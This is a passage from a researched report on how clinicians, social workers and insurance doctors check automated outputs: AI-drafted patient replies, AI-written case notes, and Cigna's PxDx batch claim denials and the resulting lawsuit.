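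Estimates of the growth in patient messages vary. KevinMD's *Can generative artificial intelligence help clinicians better manage patient messages?* puts the number of messages at 57% above its pre-pandemic level. Hu and colleagues give an increase of 157%, which is so much higher that someone may have misread "157% of the old level" as "up by 157%". NYU Stern's *Research Highlights* reports that the number of messages physicians received each day rose by more than 30% a year, a rate that would double it in under three years.

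In April 2023, the medical records software company Epic Systems announced a pilot in which generative AI would draft replies to patients. The American Society of Nephrology's *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence to Improve Kidney Care* describes broad rollouts at many health systems since then.

### What happens to a message

*Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages* (Garcia, Ma and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that Stanford's clinics tried in the summer of 2023. One AI model classified each incoming message as general, results, medications or paperwork. A second model, GPT-4, then drafted a reply using instructions for that category, the message, the note from the patient's last visit, and a few facts such as the patient's age and allergies. The system skipped messages in languages other than English, messages with attachments, and messages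 that someone else had sent on the patient's behalf.

The clinician then saw the patient's message, the draft, and two buttons, "Start with Draft" and "Start Blank Reply". As in the housing office, nothing went out until a person acted. These clinicians could ignore a draft and write their own reply, whereas the caseworkers had to deal with every draft.

*AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication* (Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues, 2024) gives examples from a similar system at the University of California San Diego. One patient wrote that their knee had improved but their elbow hurt. The AI's draft included a sentence welcoming the knee's improvement, a suggestion that the elbow might need an X-ray or physical therapy, and some lines about test results. The doctor kept the sentence about the knee and replaced the rest, explaining that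 an X-ray was unlikely to show much without a fall or other injury and that a proper examination should come first. The doctor's reply was 59 words long, down from 103 in the draft.

The message ended with a line that the San Diego system added by default, telling the patient that part of the message "was generated automatically and was reviewed and edited by" the named doctor. In this case that was true. But the system included the line in the draft before the doctor had changed anything, so a doctor who sent a draft unchanged would also be telling the patient that they had edited it.

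### Four planted errors

In an experiment published in npj Digital Medicine in April 2025, Joshua Biro and colleagues tested how well doctors check these drafts. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinics in the Baltimore–Washington area worked through 18 invented patient messages, each with an AI draft to edit and "send". Four of the drafts contained errors.

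Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists four errors in AI-drafted replies to patients. One draft misspelled the name of a medicine, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth gave generic information about stomach viruses in reply to a message about a child with textbook signs of diabetic ketoacidosis.

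In diabetic ketoacidosis, the body has so little insulin that it burns fat for fuel, and acids build up in the blood. It often causes vomiting and stomach pain, so people can mistake it for a stomach bug. It may be the first sign that a child has diabetes. Without hospital treatment, the child can fall into a coma and die. A parent who received the draft under their doctor's name would have had good reason to keep the child at home. Only five of the 20 physicians caught the problem.

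At least 13 of the 20 physicians missed each of the four errors, and the average physician missed two-thirds of them. Only one physician corrected all four. Seven to nine physicians (35% to 45%) sent each faulty draft without any edits. Since at least 13 missed the error in each draft, at least four must have edited the draft but left the error in. A health system that treated any edit as proof of a proper check would have counted those replies as safe.

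In a survey afterwards, 95% of the 20 physicians called the drafts helpful, 90% trusted them, 80% said they reduced mental workload and 75% considered them safe to use. Nineteen of the 20 had just sent at least one reply containing an error, including at least 14 of the 15 who considered the drafts safe.

Biro and colleagues suggest that the physicians became less watchful because most drafts were fine. They also mention burnout and the difficulty of thinking of another diagnosis once a plausible one is on the screen. The experiment can't separate these explanations. Every message came with a draft, so it also can't show how many physicians would have missed the ketoacidosis when writing from scratch. Some might have thought of a stomach virus on their own, though hardly any would have made the same misspelling. Skitka's flight simulator study included a group without the computer aid to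 measure how often people erred unaided.

The sample is small too. If 15 of 20 physicians miss an error, the true miss rate among similar physicians could plausibly be anywhere from about half to nine in ten. The patients were fictional, which may have made the physicians less careful, and no physician had an existing relationship with them. The researchers also deliberately made errors common, planting them in four of the 18 drafts. Hu and colleagues review an experiment without planted errors, in which cancer doctors judged that about 7% of GPT-4's replies to 100 invented messages posed a risk of severe harm or death if nobody corrected them.

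Clinicians use the drafts much more selectively in real clinics. In one live pilot covered by the same review, they used only 2.6% of drafts with little or no editing. This gives patients some protection, because a bad draft that the doctor discards can't reach them directly. It also means most drafts save no writing.

### Time spent on drafts in real clinics

Soumik Mandal and colleagues at New York University used computer logs to follow 75 healthcare professionals from October 2023 to August 2024 (*Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication*, 2025). When an AI-drafted reply to a patient was available, they started from it 19.4% of the time. That share rose from 12% to 20% as the health system improved the instructions to the AI.

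Replies that started from an AI draft took a median of 331 seconds, about 7% less than the 355 seconds for replies written from scratch, according to NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings*. The comparison was not randomized, so clinicians may have used drafts for messages that were easier to answer.

The system also drafted replies to the 80% of messages that never received a reply. Of every 100 messages, about 20 get a reply. If clinicians start from the draft in 19.4% of those cases, they use about four drafts and save roughly a minute and a half in total. The other 96 drafts would cancel that saving if each took one second of somebody's attention.

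TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* quotes the researchers' estimate that reading both the message and the draft takes 135% longer than reading the message alone. For a message that takes 20 seconds to read, the draft adds 27 seconds, which is more than a clinician saves by using it. The researchers couldn't tell how often people read drafts and then ignored them.

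The San Diego study is better evidence of cause and effect because Tai-Seale and colleagues randomly assigned 52 volunteer physicians to get the drafts immediately or three weeks later. They also followed 70 of the volunteers' colleagues who did not take part. With drafts, physicians spent 21.8% longer reading before they began a reply, and their replies were 17.9% longer. They spent 5.9% less time replying, but that difference could easily be chance. The researchers had planned the study to detect a 20% saving, so they might have missed a small one.

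*Beyond accuracy and time saved* (Wang and Wang, 2026) cites a longer pilot with better results. Staff used 38% of drafts and responded 13 seconds faster on average, but support staff saved 23 seconds and clinicians only three. A clinic could still benefit if support staff took over more of the messages, although they would also have to do more of the checking.

Hu and colleagues reviewed 23 studies, only seven of them in working clinics, and found no strong evidence that AI drafts save time. Average use in the pilots was at most about 20%. All seven clinic studies used GPT-4, which is now far behind the best models, so these results are weak evidence of what a current system could do. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues, 2026), six clinicians rated drafts for 51 messages without knowing which system had written them.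 On a four-point scale of editing effort, they gave Epic's drafts 2.38 and those from two newer models 1.46 and 1.41, but nobody timed the editing.

### How much of a draft a doctor would keep

Better models may still write replies that a particular doctor wouldn't send. In July 2026, Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues at Dartmouth College presented a way to measure this in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* They drew on 146,000 exchanges between patients and clinicians at a health system that did not use AI drafts. They had models draft replies to several hundred messages and compared each draft with what a clinician had written.

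They calculated two proportions. Precision is the share of the draft that the clinician could keep, and recall is the share of the clinician's own reply that the draft already contains. The score for a draft is the harmonic mean of the two:

score = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

This kind of average is low if either number is low, so a model can't score well by writing a very long draft that includes everything. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the large commercial models tested, had a precision of 0.20 and a recall of 0.43. A clinician would have had to delete about four-fifths of its draft and write more than half of the reply. Its average score was 0.26, which Seegmiller and colleagues interpret as a 26% reduction in editing.

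The researchers also treated one clinician's reply as a draft for another, and the score was 0.24. The AI's drafts were therefore about as close to a given doctor's reply as a colleague's would have been. A low score doesn't mean that a draft was wrong, but even a good draft may need a lot of rewriting to suit the person who signs it.

The drafts also differed from clinicians' replies in a way that matters for safety. Clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies, whereas models without special instructions or training did so in 2%. The models gave a medical assessment in 89% of drafts, compared with 34% for clinicians. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* gives the example of a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux who was worried about constant nausea. The AI suggested she might need to adjust her diet, while the physician asked whether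 she could be pregnant.

The same article warns that doctors may spend longer editing drafts than they would writing replies, but the researchers have left measuring that time to future work. Tim Burdick, a family doctor on the team, says colleagues save about 25% of their time on shorter messages. He guesses that doctors would have to edit less than 30% of a draft for it to be much help.

### Why the work can feel easier but take as long

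At Stanford, 73 clinicians completed surveys before and after the five-week pilot. Their average mental workload score fell from 61 to 47 on a 100-point scale, and their average exhaustion score fell from 1.95 to 1.62 on a scale of 0 to 4. The time they took to reply did not change significantly. Garcia and colleagues suggest that editing may be less tiring than writing even when it takes as long.

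One clinician's comment supports this. The drafts, they wrote, helped with the "translation" of medical understanding into language for patients, which they had never realised was work. Another complained of having to read each draft before starting on the patient's request, in case it was inappropriate. Both could be right, since a doctor may be spared the effort of finding the words and spend the time reading instead. In San Diego, the physicians who got the drafts first had been taking a median of 26 seconds to read a message and 70 to reply. In the fourth to sixth weeks with drafts, they took 31 and 65. (Medians don't strictly add up, but about five seconds seem to have moved from writing to reading.)

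The average clinician in the Stanford pilot started from a draft fewer than nine times in five weeks, which seems too little to make the whole job feel so much lighter. People who answered the surveys may have used the tool more than others. The pilot had no comparison group, and Garcia and colleagues acknowledge that novelty and the knowledge of being studied may have improved the survey scores.

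Even if AI drafts do relieve doctors, some of the effort they remove may have protected patients. A doctor writing a reply from scratch has to decide what might be wrong and whether they know enough to answer. A draft already supplies an answer, and the Dartmouth results suggest that it will seldom begin by asking a question. In Biro's experiment, most physicians reported less mental work and most missed the child's ketoacidosis. Nobody has shown that one caused the other, but a workload survey can't distinguish time saved on typing from a reduction in how much doctors think about the patient's problem.

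### Who answers for a bad reply

Suppose a doctor sends the reply about stomach viruses and the child ends up in intensive care. The doctor is plainly responsible for part of this, because the warning signs were in the parent's message, on the same screen as the draft, and a doctor is trained to recognise them. The doctor could also have clicked on the blank reply. The operators in Elish's moral crumple zones had much less control.

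There is less reason to blame the doctor for some of the other planted errors. If the AI gives outdated vaccination advice, the health system can correct the AI's instructions once, so that each doctor doesn't have to catch the mistake separately. Software could check the medicine named in a draft against the patient's prescriptions. The health system also decides which messages get a draft. Stanford has a rule against drafting replies to people who write on a patient's behalf. Under that rule, a message that a parent sent this way would have reached the doctor without a draft suggesting a stomach virus.

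Health systems that promote these tools tend to rely on the doctor's check. NYU Stern says the tools could dramatically reduce physicians' burden "as long as human providers review AI drafts before they are sent". But the review takes up much of the time that the drafts are supposed to save. If a health system expects doctors to answer more messages because they have AI, it is counting on time savings that studies have mostly not found, and doctors can most easily make up the difference by reading less carefully. The managers who set the workload then share the blame for a missed diagnosis, even though the patient sees only the doctor's name.

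A health system that employs the doctor may have to pay for the doctor's negligence under vicarious liability. The family would then get compensation, but a finding against the doctor wouldn't require anyone to examine how the health system chose or monitored the software. Hu and colleagues call for clearer guidelines on accountability and note that clinicians get little guidance on working with the drafts.

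A health system can't assume that its doctors check everything. In *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues (2026) surveyed staff at a Romanian hospital, 56 of whom regularly used AI to write clinical documents. These users estimated that they checked an average of 70% of its outputs line by line, and those who trusted the AI more checked less. Almost two-thirds had come across an error that could have affected a patient. They mostly used ChatGPT on their own initiative, so their habits may differ from those of doctors who receive AI drafts in their inbox. But the researchers' recommendation that institutions specify what checking they expect and monitor whether it happens applies to both groups.

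Counting edits won't show whether doctors are reviewing drafts properly because, as Wang and Wang point out, a low edit rate may mean that the drafts are good, that the review is superficial, or that staff are deferring to the AI. They recommend auditing a mix of random and high-risk cases, naming someone responsible for each measure, and suspending the tool if serious errors get through or staff bypass the review. For patient messages, an auditor would have to read the sent reply alongside the patient's message, since for each faulty draft in Biro's study, at least four of the 20 physicians made edits without fixing the error.

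## Social workers who check AI-written case records

A social worker who checks an AI-written record of a home visit has to compare it with a conversation that is over, whereas a radiologist can look at a scan again and a doctor checking an AI-drafted reply can reread the patient's message. British councils employ social workers to assess what help adults need and to protect children at risk. Their records inform later decisions about a family, sometimes in court, and people who grew up in care may later ask to read their own files.

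Social workers spend only about 20% of the working week face to face with the people they help, according to *Scribe and prejudice?* (Parker, 2026), an article about a study of the same name by the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research organisation. Much of the rest goes on documents. Stephen Morgan runs the council's social work services in Dumfries and Galloway, a large rural area of Scotland. In *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?*, a February 2026 webinar held by CELCIS, the Scottish children's care centre, Morgan said that staff who worked with children and families there were working an average of nine unpaid extra hours a week. They spent more than a day a week travelling and about a third of their time on administration.

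Morgan considered hiring administrators, but the council had no budget for them and might have had to cut frontline posts to pay their wages. An AI transcription tool called Magic Notes seemed to offer the same relief much sooner. Morgan tried it first in the adult protection team, partly because that team had so many vacancies. Many other councils have made similar choices, and 85 local authorities used one such tool in 2025. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Transcribing trust* notes that Keir Starmer, then prime minister, claimed AI could "almost halve" the time social workers spend on paperwork.

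### How a visit becomes a record

In Dumfries and Galloway, social workers record visits on a phone with the family's consent. Beam's Magic Notes software transcribes the conversation, and an AI model writes a note using a template the worker has chosen. The worker must edit the note before pasting it into the council's case system. Beam deletes the recording within 90 days. Morgan would refuse to use a tool that could write to the case system by itself, because a person has to take responsibility for each record. Some other councils are considering automating the transfer.

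The template affects what the note leaves out. Morgan says the general meeting template will include talk about the weather and the weekend's football, while the formal supervision template drops it. For case notes, the council gave Beam 10 or 20 anonymised examples of good recording to imitate.

Morgan calls the tool a Dictaphone and a typist in one. That is a fair description of how it produces a transcript, but writing a summary also involves selecting which parts of a conversation matter, which a typist doesn't do. Some social workers do use the tool more like a Dictaphone, dictating their own notes in the car after a visit.

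### What the Ada Lovelace study found

The Institute's researchers carried out 39 interviews across 17 local authorities in England and Scotland between spring and autumn 2025, according to a summary by CASCAIDr (2026), an advice organisation for adult social care. Most interviewees were social workers who had used the tools, and the rest were senior council managers and experts from industry and universities.

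Almost all the social workers said the tools helped them. Some had halved the time they spent producing documents, while others occasionally saved two or three minutes. Professional Social Work Magazine's *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies* quotes one who had stopped turning on a laptop at weekends and mentions another who could see four times as many people in a month. Several said they listened better when they weren't taking notes.

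Social workers differed in how they checked the AI's work. Some spent two minutes looking for glaring errors and then pasted the text into the council's system. Others went through it line by line, and a few of these took so long that they saved no time. Parker writes that some spent hours checking.

The most serious error the social workers described was a false report that a client had suicidal thoughts. The client had "at no point" talked about them, and the social worker removed the claim before it reached the official record. Other drafts contained wrong names or what one worker called "gibberish". One focused on trivial details such as the weather or a pet when the important fact was that a child's parents were having distressing arguments. Another social worker called the tool's language about children "horrific" and spent a lot of time correcting it. Some errors got through, including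 wrong names and a conversation about a cat that ended up in a child's file.

Interviews like these can show that errors happen but not how often. The researchers didn't draw a random sample of records or check notes against recordings, and nobody can report an error in their own work that they failed to notice. None of the interviewees said that AI errors had slipped into their own records, though some had seen them in colleagues' work. The Institute may have happened to interview careful workers, but it is at least as likely that some of them had missed errors too. A council could estimate the error rate by having someone check a random sample of finished notes against the recordings before the developer deletes the recordings.

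### Why these errors are hard to catch

The social worker may be the only person who can tell that a record is wrong. Managers in Dumfries and Galloway also review records, and Morgan wants them to make sure each one is personal to the family and doesn't look as though AI wrote it. This should catch text pasted in without much thought. But a manager who wasn't at the visit can't tell from the page whether a client mentioned suicide, and later readers have less reason to question a note that sounds more human. The Institute would rather make AI-written records easy to identify, so that a court, for example, can decide how much weight to give them. The family could also spot a mistake, but they may not read the file for years.

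The social worker's memory is not a very reliable check either. Someone who reviews a note on the afternoon of the visit will probably remember what the client said. After several more visits the details start to blur, and a plausible but wrong sentence about low mood may seem familiar. Social workers also forgot details when they wrote their own records, but they usually had rough notes to go back to. A worker who has stopped taking notes to listen better has only the AI's version and the transcript it was based on.

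Going back to the transcript takes time. An hour's conversation at 150 words a minute comes to 9,000 words, which would take more than half an hour to read. The transcript can also be wrong. These tools may do worse with some accents and speech impediments, and it is hard to get a clear recording on a hospital ward or with a large family who talk over one another. The worker might have to listen to the recording to settle what someone said.

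Some errors are also much easier to notice than others. Gibberish is obvious. A false report of suicidal thoughts reads smoothly, but the claim is so serious that a worker who was in the room would probably question it. Omissions and misplaced emphasis are harder to notice because a summary can have either without containing a false sentence.

Parker gives the example of a slight but persistent gender bias in AI summaries. Suppose the software tended to describe mothers as "emotional" and fathers in the same state as "under pressure". Each note might be defensible, and the pattern would show up only if someone compared hundreds of them. A social worker reading one note at a time would be unlikely to notice the bias, however carefully they read. Only the council or the developer could realistically look for it.

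### Who is responsible for the record

According to findings listed in Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks*, social workers take full responsibility for these tools. They accept it because their profession already expects them to answer for their records. Nobody else has as clear a duty to make sure the records are accurate. Social workers worry most about data protection, but they regard it as a job for the council and the developer.

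Social workers' preparation for checking AI-written records varied. Dumfries and Galloway trained 1,100 staff and let them decide whether to use the tool. About 300 now use it regularly. Elsewhere, some social workers told the Institute that they hadn't had enough training to benefit from the tool. Blackmore (2026), in slides for the regulator Social Work England, reports that 86% of social workers who had qualified in the previous five years received no specific preparation for using AI in practice.

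Councils also disagreed about where AI could be used. Some banned transcription tools from statutory work, such as legally required assessments, while others allowed them if the worker reviewed the output and the client consented. Some police forces banned the tools from meetings with social workers and children. Individual social workers often had to make sense of these differing rules alone.

When councils evaluated the tools, they mostly counted hours saved, assessments completed and people waiting. One social worker said that team discussions were more often about time saved than about quality. A few councils with more resources looked beyond these measures, and some involved people with experience of care. But a council that buys software because it is short of staff has a strong reason to show that the software saves time, and checking records for accuracy costs money that the council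 may not have. The social worker is then responsible for accuracy that the employer has never measured. The Institute's researchers warned that errors from the software could bring social workers "professional or legal repercussions".

The British Association of Social Workers (BASW), the professional body, published *Generative AI and Social Work Practice Guidance* in March 2025. In it, BASW tells social workers to check AI outputs carefully and use their professional judgment. According to Community Care's *First practice guidance for AI in social work warns of bias*, BASW also asked employers and regulators for clear guidance, and wanted AI to free up time for work with families rather than justify redundancies or higher caseloads.

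According to Blackmore's slides, Social Work England's position is that social workers are responsible for the accuracy of their records and for how they use AI, though the slides also call for governance by employers and at national level. The regulator has been unsure how much detail to give. Social Work England's *Exploring artificial intelligence (AI) in social work practice* reports that people at a meeting the regulator held on AI debated whether prescriptive guidance might undermine the principle that social workers are accountable for their own use of AI. That worry seems misplaced, because a rule that social workers must compare names, risks and quotations with the transcript would make it easier to hold them to account than an instruction to "check carefully". Participants also objected that detailed rules would soon be out of date, which is a better argument against them.

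Social workers do not always decide for themselves whether to use AI. Social Work England's *The emerging use of artificial intelligence (AI) in social work* covers a survey of 155 social workers, 40% of whom said they had used it with direction from their employer.

On 20 November 2026 the government published its first guidance on AI for both children's and adult social care in England. It is aimed mainly at local authorities and sets out principles on governance, accountability, data protection and professional oversight. Isabelle Trowler, the chief social worker for children, says in the Department of Health and Social Care's *New AI guidance to cut paperwork and free more time for care* (2026) that organisations "must take responsibility for governing, implementing and supporting its use". This comes closer to the Institute's request for accountability that extends beyond the individual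 worker. But the guidance is non-statutory. Social Work England can still discipline a social worker for an inaccurate record, but it cannot discipline a council for leaving too little time to check it.

### What happens to the time saved

The same press release reports that in a Swindon pilot, the average time to write up an assessment of an adult's needs fell from 4 hours to 1.5. The conversation also got shorter, from 1.5 hours to 30 minutes, even though the tool is supposed to give social workers more time with people. Less note-taking might explain part of the drop. Staff told Morgan that writing things down used to take up 30% to 40% of some complex meetings, but cutting that from a 90-minute conversation would still leave about an hour. The department doesn't explain the rest of the drop, and it gives no figures for accuracy.

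Parker argues that councils should protect the saved time so that social workers can check the records, and should include the checking in any estimate of costs and benefits. In Swindon, AI saved 2.5 hours on each write-up. If that figure didn't already account for checking, and a careful check took an hour, the real saving would be 1.5 hours. A council that filled all 2.5 hours with new work would leave no time for the check.

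Some managers already had plans for the time saved. One wanted to test whether AI would let social workers make two home visits a day instead of one, and others set a number of people their staff should see each week. At a council that had adopted AI to reduce its backlog, social workers got through many more cases but worked the same long hours. Another council bought a tool to improve work-life balance, and its social workers were delighted to log off at five.

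Morgan told staff from the start that the tool was not a way to save money, and has chosen not to give them more cases. The council's figures support that decision. Staff in the pilot saved up to nine hours a week, and a separate exercise had found children's social workers doing nine hours of unpaid overtime. If the saving is similar across teams, it would do little more than return staff to their contracted hours.

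In November 2026, Worcestershire County Council was consulting on removing 22 full-time posts in children's and adult social care and having AI take on administrative work, according to *Worcestershire council eyes AI as 22 social care roles face axe* (Eichler, 2026). This is closer to what BASW feared. The council faces a £98 million budget gap. Its transcription tool could free 20% to 30% of social workers' time. The union Unison says the posts are critical to safeguarding, while Adam Kent, the council's deputy leader, says AI is a way to transform services, not to remove staff. If the posts go, the council will need much of the freed time to cover their work, whether or not anyone has worked out how long it takes to check the AI-written records.

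There is a reasonable case for using AI notes even if social workers don't check them perfectly. Parker accepts that they may be as good as an overstretched social worker's own notes, or better. Morgan remembers writing very detailed records when newly qualified and much shorter ones later, when time was short, and likes being able to recover a child's exact words from a transcript. *Making Visible, Making Invisible*, by Joung, Nam and colleagues, describes a two-week trial of an AI scribe with four South Korean social workers, who said it brought up information they had missed in interviews with older clients. The trial was tiny, but the result is plausible because people in a hurry leave things out.

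AI notes can also contain things that nobody said. A short handwritten note looks incomplete, so the next reader knows to ask questions, but a long, fluent note with an invented sentence looks complete. Nobody has measured how often each kind of record goes wrong, so it is unclear which does more harm.

The public seems to accept AI notes as long as someone checks them. Jed Meers, a law lecturer at the University of York, told the CELCIS webinar about an experiment in which English carers read one of three versions of a care assessment. In the first, the social worker took notes by hand. In the second, AI wrote a summary that the social worker checked. The third also used an AI summary but didn't mention a check, and carers rated it much lower on almost everything. They thought the checked summary was more transparent than handwritten notes but worse for privacy. Carers were not told how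 thoroughly the social worker had checked it.

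## Insurance doctors who sign batches of claim denials

American health insurers generally pay only for care that is "medically necessary". ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation, explained in a 2023 investigation of Cigna, one of the country's largest insurers, that many states require an insurer's doctor to review a claim before the company refuses it on that ground. Regulators expect these doctors, called medical directors, to examine the patient's records, read the company's coverage policy and use their own judgment. Cigna's medical directors spent very little time on each claim because the company had designed a process that required almost none, whereas British councils turned to AI notes because they couldn't fill or fund enough posts.

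The requirement covers only refusals on medical grounds, so software can approve a claim, or reject it for a clerical error, without a doctor. For example, Medicare, the federal health insurance programme mainly for people over 65, automatically rejects claims with the wrong billing codes. But whether a patient needed a test can depend on symptoms and history that a billing code leaves out.

### How PxDx worked

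PxDx is short for "procedure to diagnosis". For each procedure on a list, Cigna recorded the diagnoses it would pay for. When a clinic sent a bill, software compared the procedure code with the diagnosis code. If they matched, Cigna paid automatically. If they didn't, the software sent the claim to a medical director, who signed off on denials in batches. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," a former Cigna doctor told ProPublica.

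Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, had a blood test in 2021 because his physician suspected that vitamin D deficiency was causing his bone pain. The test confirmed the deficiency. Cigna refused to pay the $350 bill in a letter signed by a medical director who denied about 60,000 claims in one month. On appeal, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because the records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency, although van Terheyden would have needed a test to document one. An independent doctor ruled in his favour seven months after the test.

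Matching codes works badly when a test is meant to find out whether the patient has the diagnosis that would justify it. A doctor reading the file might have noticed this, but the second Cigna doctor cited the records and still got it wrong. More time gives reviewers a chance to find an error but doesn't guarantee that they will.

### What five minutes a claim would have taken

Internal documents obtained by ProPublica and The Capitol Forum showed that Cigna's doctors denied over 300,000 claims through PxDx in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The table shows how much work longer reviews would have required, assuming each doctor works 320 hours in two months.

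| Average time per claim | Total hours | Full-time doctors needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 seconds | 100 | 0.3 |
| 1 minute | 5,000 | 16 |
| 5 minutes | 25,000 | 78 |

One doctor working full time could have signed all the denials in under three weeks, but Cigna would have needed about 78 doctors to give each claim five minutes.

Cigna had more control than the housing office over its reviewers' workload, because it chose which claims to refuse. In 2014 it was paying every claim for a nerve test without looking at the patient's file. It then considered adding the test to the PxDx list, and estimated that this would produce more than 17,800 denials a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial. Cigna acknowledged in an internal presentation that the denials would "create a negative customer experience", but it added the test anyway.

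Former executives said an ordinary denial, in which a nurse screened the claim before a medical director reviewed it, could cost a few hundred dollars. At that price, Cigna would have lost money by denying claims for the nerve tests. Alan Muney, the former paediatrician whose team developed PxDx, said that reviewing every rejection manually would be an "administrative hassle" and would mean hiring many more medical directors.

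A short check might still have been affordable. At an assumed but plausible $150 an hour for a medical director, five minutes would cost $12.50, less than a tenth of the expected saving on each nerve test. But the doctor would also have needed useful information to review. Two former Cigna doctors said the claims sent to them for denial lacked even basic details such as the patient's race and gender, and obtaining the full records would have added to the cost.

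Cigna sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard of how many PxDx cases they had cleared. One director denied 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022, another more than 80,000, and a third more than 63,000 in two months early that year. If the overall figure of 300,000 denials covers the same two months, these three directors signed most of them.

### Cigna's reply

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. In a press release, Cigna (2023) described PxDx as a way to pay doctors faster for about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, such as chemical peels and vitamin D screenings. It said that patients had already received the care and that clinics in its network shouldn't bill them for a denied claim. On its fact page, Cigna said it automatically paid 94% of the claims that went through PxDx. If the other 6% are the 300,000 denials, PxDx handled about five million claims in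 those two months, although the two figures may come from different periods.

The company also insisted that PxDx was "simple sorting technology" and involved no AI, machine learning or algorithms. Its claim about AI is persuasive, because comparing two codes against a list requires no learning or prediction, but a fixed procedure for sorting claims does seem to be an algorithm. In a later court filing, Cigna (2025) still rejected the word "algorithm" but admitted using PxDx to determine whether certain services were medically necessary. The case is relevant to AI because a reviewer can approve a recommendation without examining it, whether it comes from a lookup table or a language model. A language model can also produce a plausible explanation for each denial, which might make the reviewer less likely to open the file.

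Cigna said a clinic could resubmit a denied claim with an updated diagnosis code and be paid automatically. This makes a mistaken denial easier to fix, but it also suggests that some denials resulted from how a clinic had filled in a form. No doctor at Cigna would have judged what the patient needed, either when the claim was denied or when it was paid.

Cigna denied profiting from refusals and said the savings went to its clients, mostly employers. That is true where an employer pays its staff's medical bills and hires Cigna to process them, but Cigna pays the bills where it provides the insurance itself. Muney believed that PxDx had saved billions of dollars and helped the company's bottom line. He also argued that everyone gains when insurers stop paying for care that nobody needs, and Cigna cites research finding that vitamin D tests don't improve treatment for patients without particular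 diagnoses. That is a reason to have a clear rule about which tests a plan covers, but it doesn't explain why a doctor should sign each refusal as though they had considered the patient.

Appeals revealed little about whether the denials were right. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal after a PxDx review. Axios' *AI lawsuits spread to health* (2023) reports that around 80% of the decisions Cigna customers appealed were reversed. At those rates, 300,000 denials would lead to 15,000 appeals and 12,000 reversals, and the other 285,000 denials would never be reviewed again. Patients who didn't appeal probably had weaker cases on average, so the 80% can't be applied to them, but many people also pay a bill of a few hundred dollars rather than argue. An insurer that treated every unchallenged denial as correct would greatly underestimate its errors.

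### *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*

Suzanne Kisting-Leung and Ayesha Smiley sued Cigna in July 2023, four months after ProPublica's article. Smiley soon dropped out. InsuranceNewsNet's *Plaintiff drops out of lawsuit accusing Cigna of improperly rejecting claims* quotes the company's reply that the women's claims had not gone through PxDx and that one of them wasn't a Cigna customer. By June 2024, the *Third Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) had six plaintiffs. They wanted to represent everyone in similar employer health plans whose claims Cigna had used PxDx to deny, and a separate group in California.

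Two of the plaintiffs' three legal claims relied on ERISA, the federal law that governs employee benefit plans. One sought payment of the denied benefits, and the other accused Cigna of breaching its fiduciary duty, which requires whoever runs a plan to follow its terms and act in its members' interests. The third claim relied on California's law against unfair business practices.

The plans said that decisions about medical necessity would be made "by a Medical Director". Cigna argued that it had kept this promise because medical directors used PxDx and approved the denials. Judge Dale Drozd of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected that argument on 31 March 2025 in his *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*. He wrote that Cigna was reading the promise as satisfied "so long as a medical director pushes the button", and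 that this reading conflicted with the plan's plain language. He reached this conclusion even while assuming that Cigna had considerable freedom to interpret its plans.

California law also allows only a licensed physician or another competent health professional to refuse care as medically unnecessary. Drozd found that the complaint described a breach of this rule too. He reasoned that if doctors averaged 1.2 seconds a request, they could not even oversee the algorithm. Cigna argued that federal law overrode the rule, but Drozd held that states may regulate insurance in this way. He noted that the rule prevents Californians from accepting a lower premium in return for letting anyone or anything other than a health professional decide.

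The ruling didn't establish that Cigna had broken the law. At this stage a judge generally assumes that the complaint's factual allegations are true and decides whether they would amount to a violation. Drozd also dismissed much of the case. None of the plaintiffs had identified plan terms that entitled them to the refused benefits, so their legal claim for those benefits failed. A Cigna medical officer gave evidence that three plaintiffs' insurance claims, including Kisting-Leung's, had never gone through PxDx, and those three offered no contrary evidence. The case, which still carries her name, continued with Samantha Dababneh, Randall Rentsch and Abdulhussein Abbas.

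In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), Cigna said that the 1.2-second figure was inaccurate and wouldn't prove the plaintiffs' case anyway. The company said its medical directors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information on the claim, and could rely on policies already based on medical research. That account is hard to reconcile with the busiest director's scorecard of 121,000 claims. At ten seconds each, those claims would have taken 336 hours, or more than eight weeks of full-time work. The former Cigna doctors said the scorecard numbers were total denials. Cigna didn't answer ProPublica's detailed questions about them.

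By August 2026, only Dababneh and Rentsch remained as named plaintiffs. Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and lawyers had questioned company witnesses jointly for this case and *Snyder*, a similar case in Connecticut. In the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), the two sides asked to move the deadline for the plaintiffs' request to represent a wider class to 29 October 2026, with the last brief due in March 2027. The earlier schedule had set a trial for 30 November 2027, more than four years after Kisting-Leung sued.

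### Why the doctors are not the defendants

The complaint names Cigna and its insurance subsidiary as defendants, but none of the doctors who signed the denials. The plans gave Cigna the power to decide claims, and Cigna doesn't dispute that this made it a fiduciary. Cigna was therefore responsible for keeping the promise that a medical director would make the decisions. The plaintiffs argue that Cigna itself broke its duty through the way it organised the decisions, rather than that it is vicariously liable for its doctors' errors, so they don't have to prove that a particular doctor was careless with a particular file.

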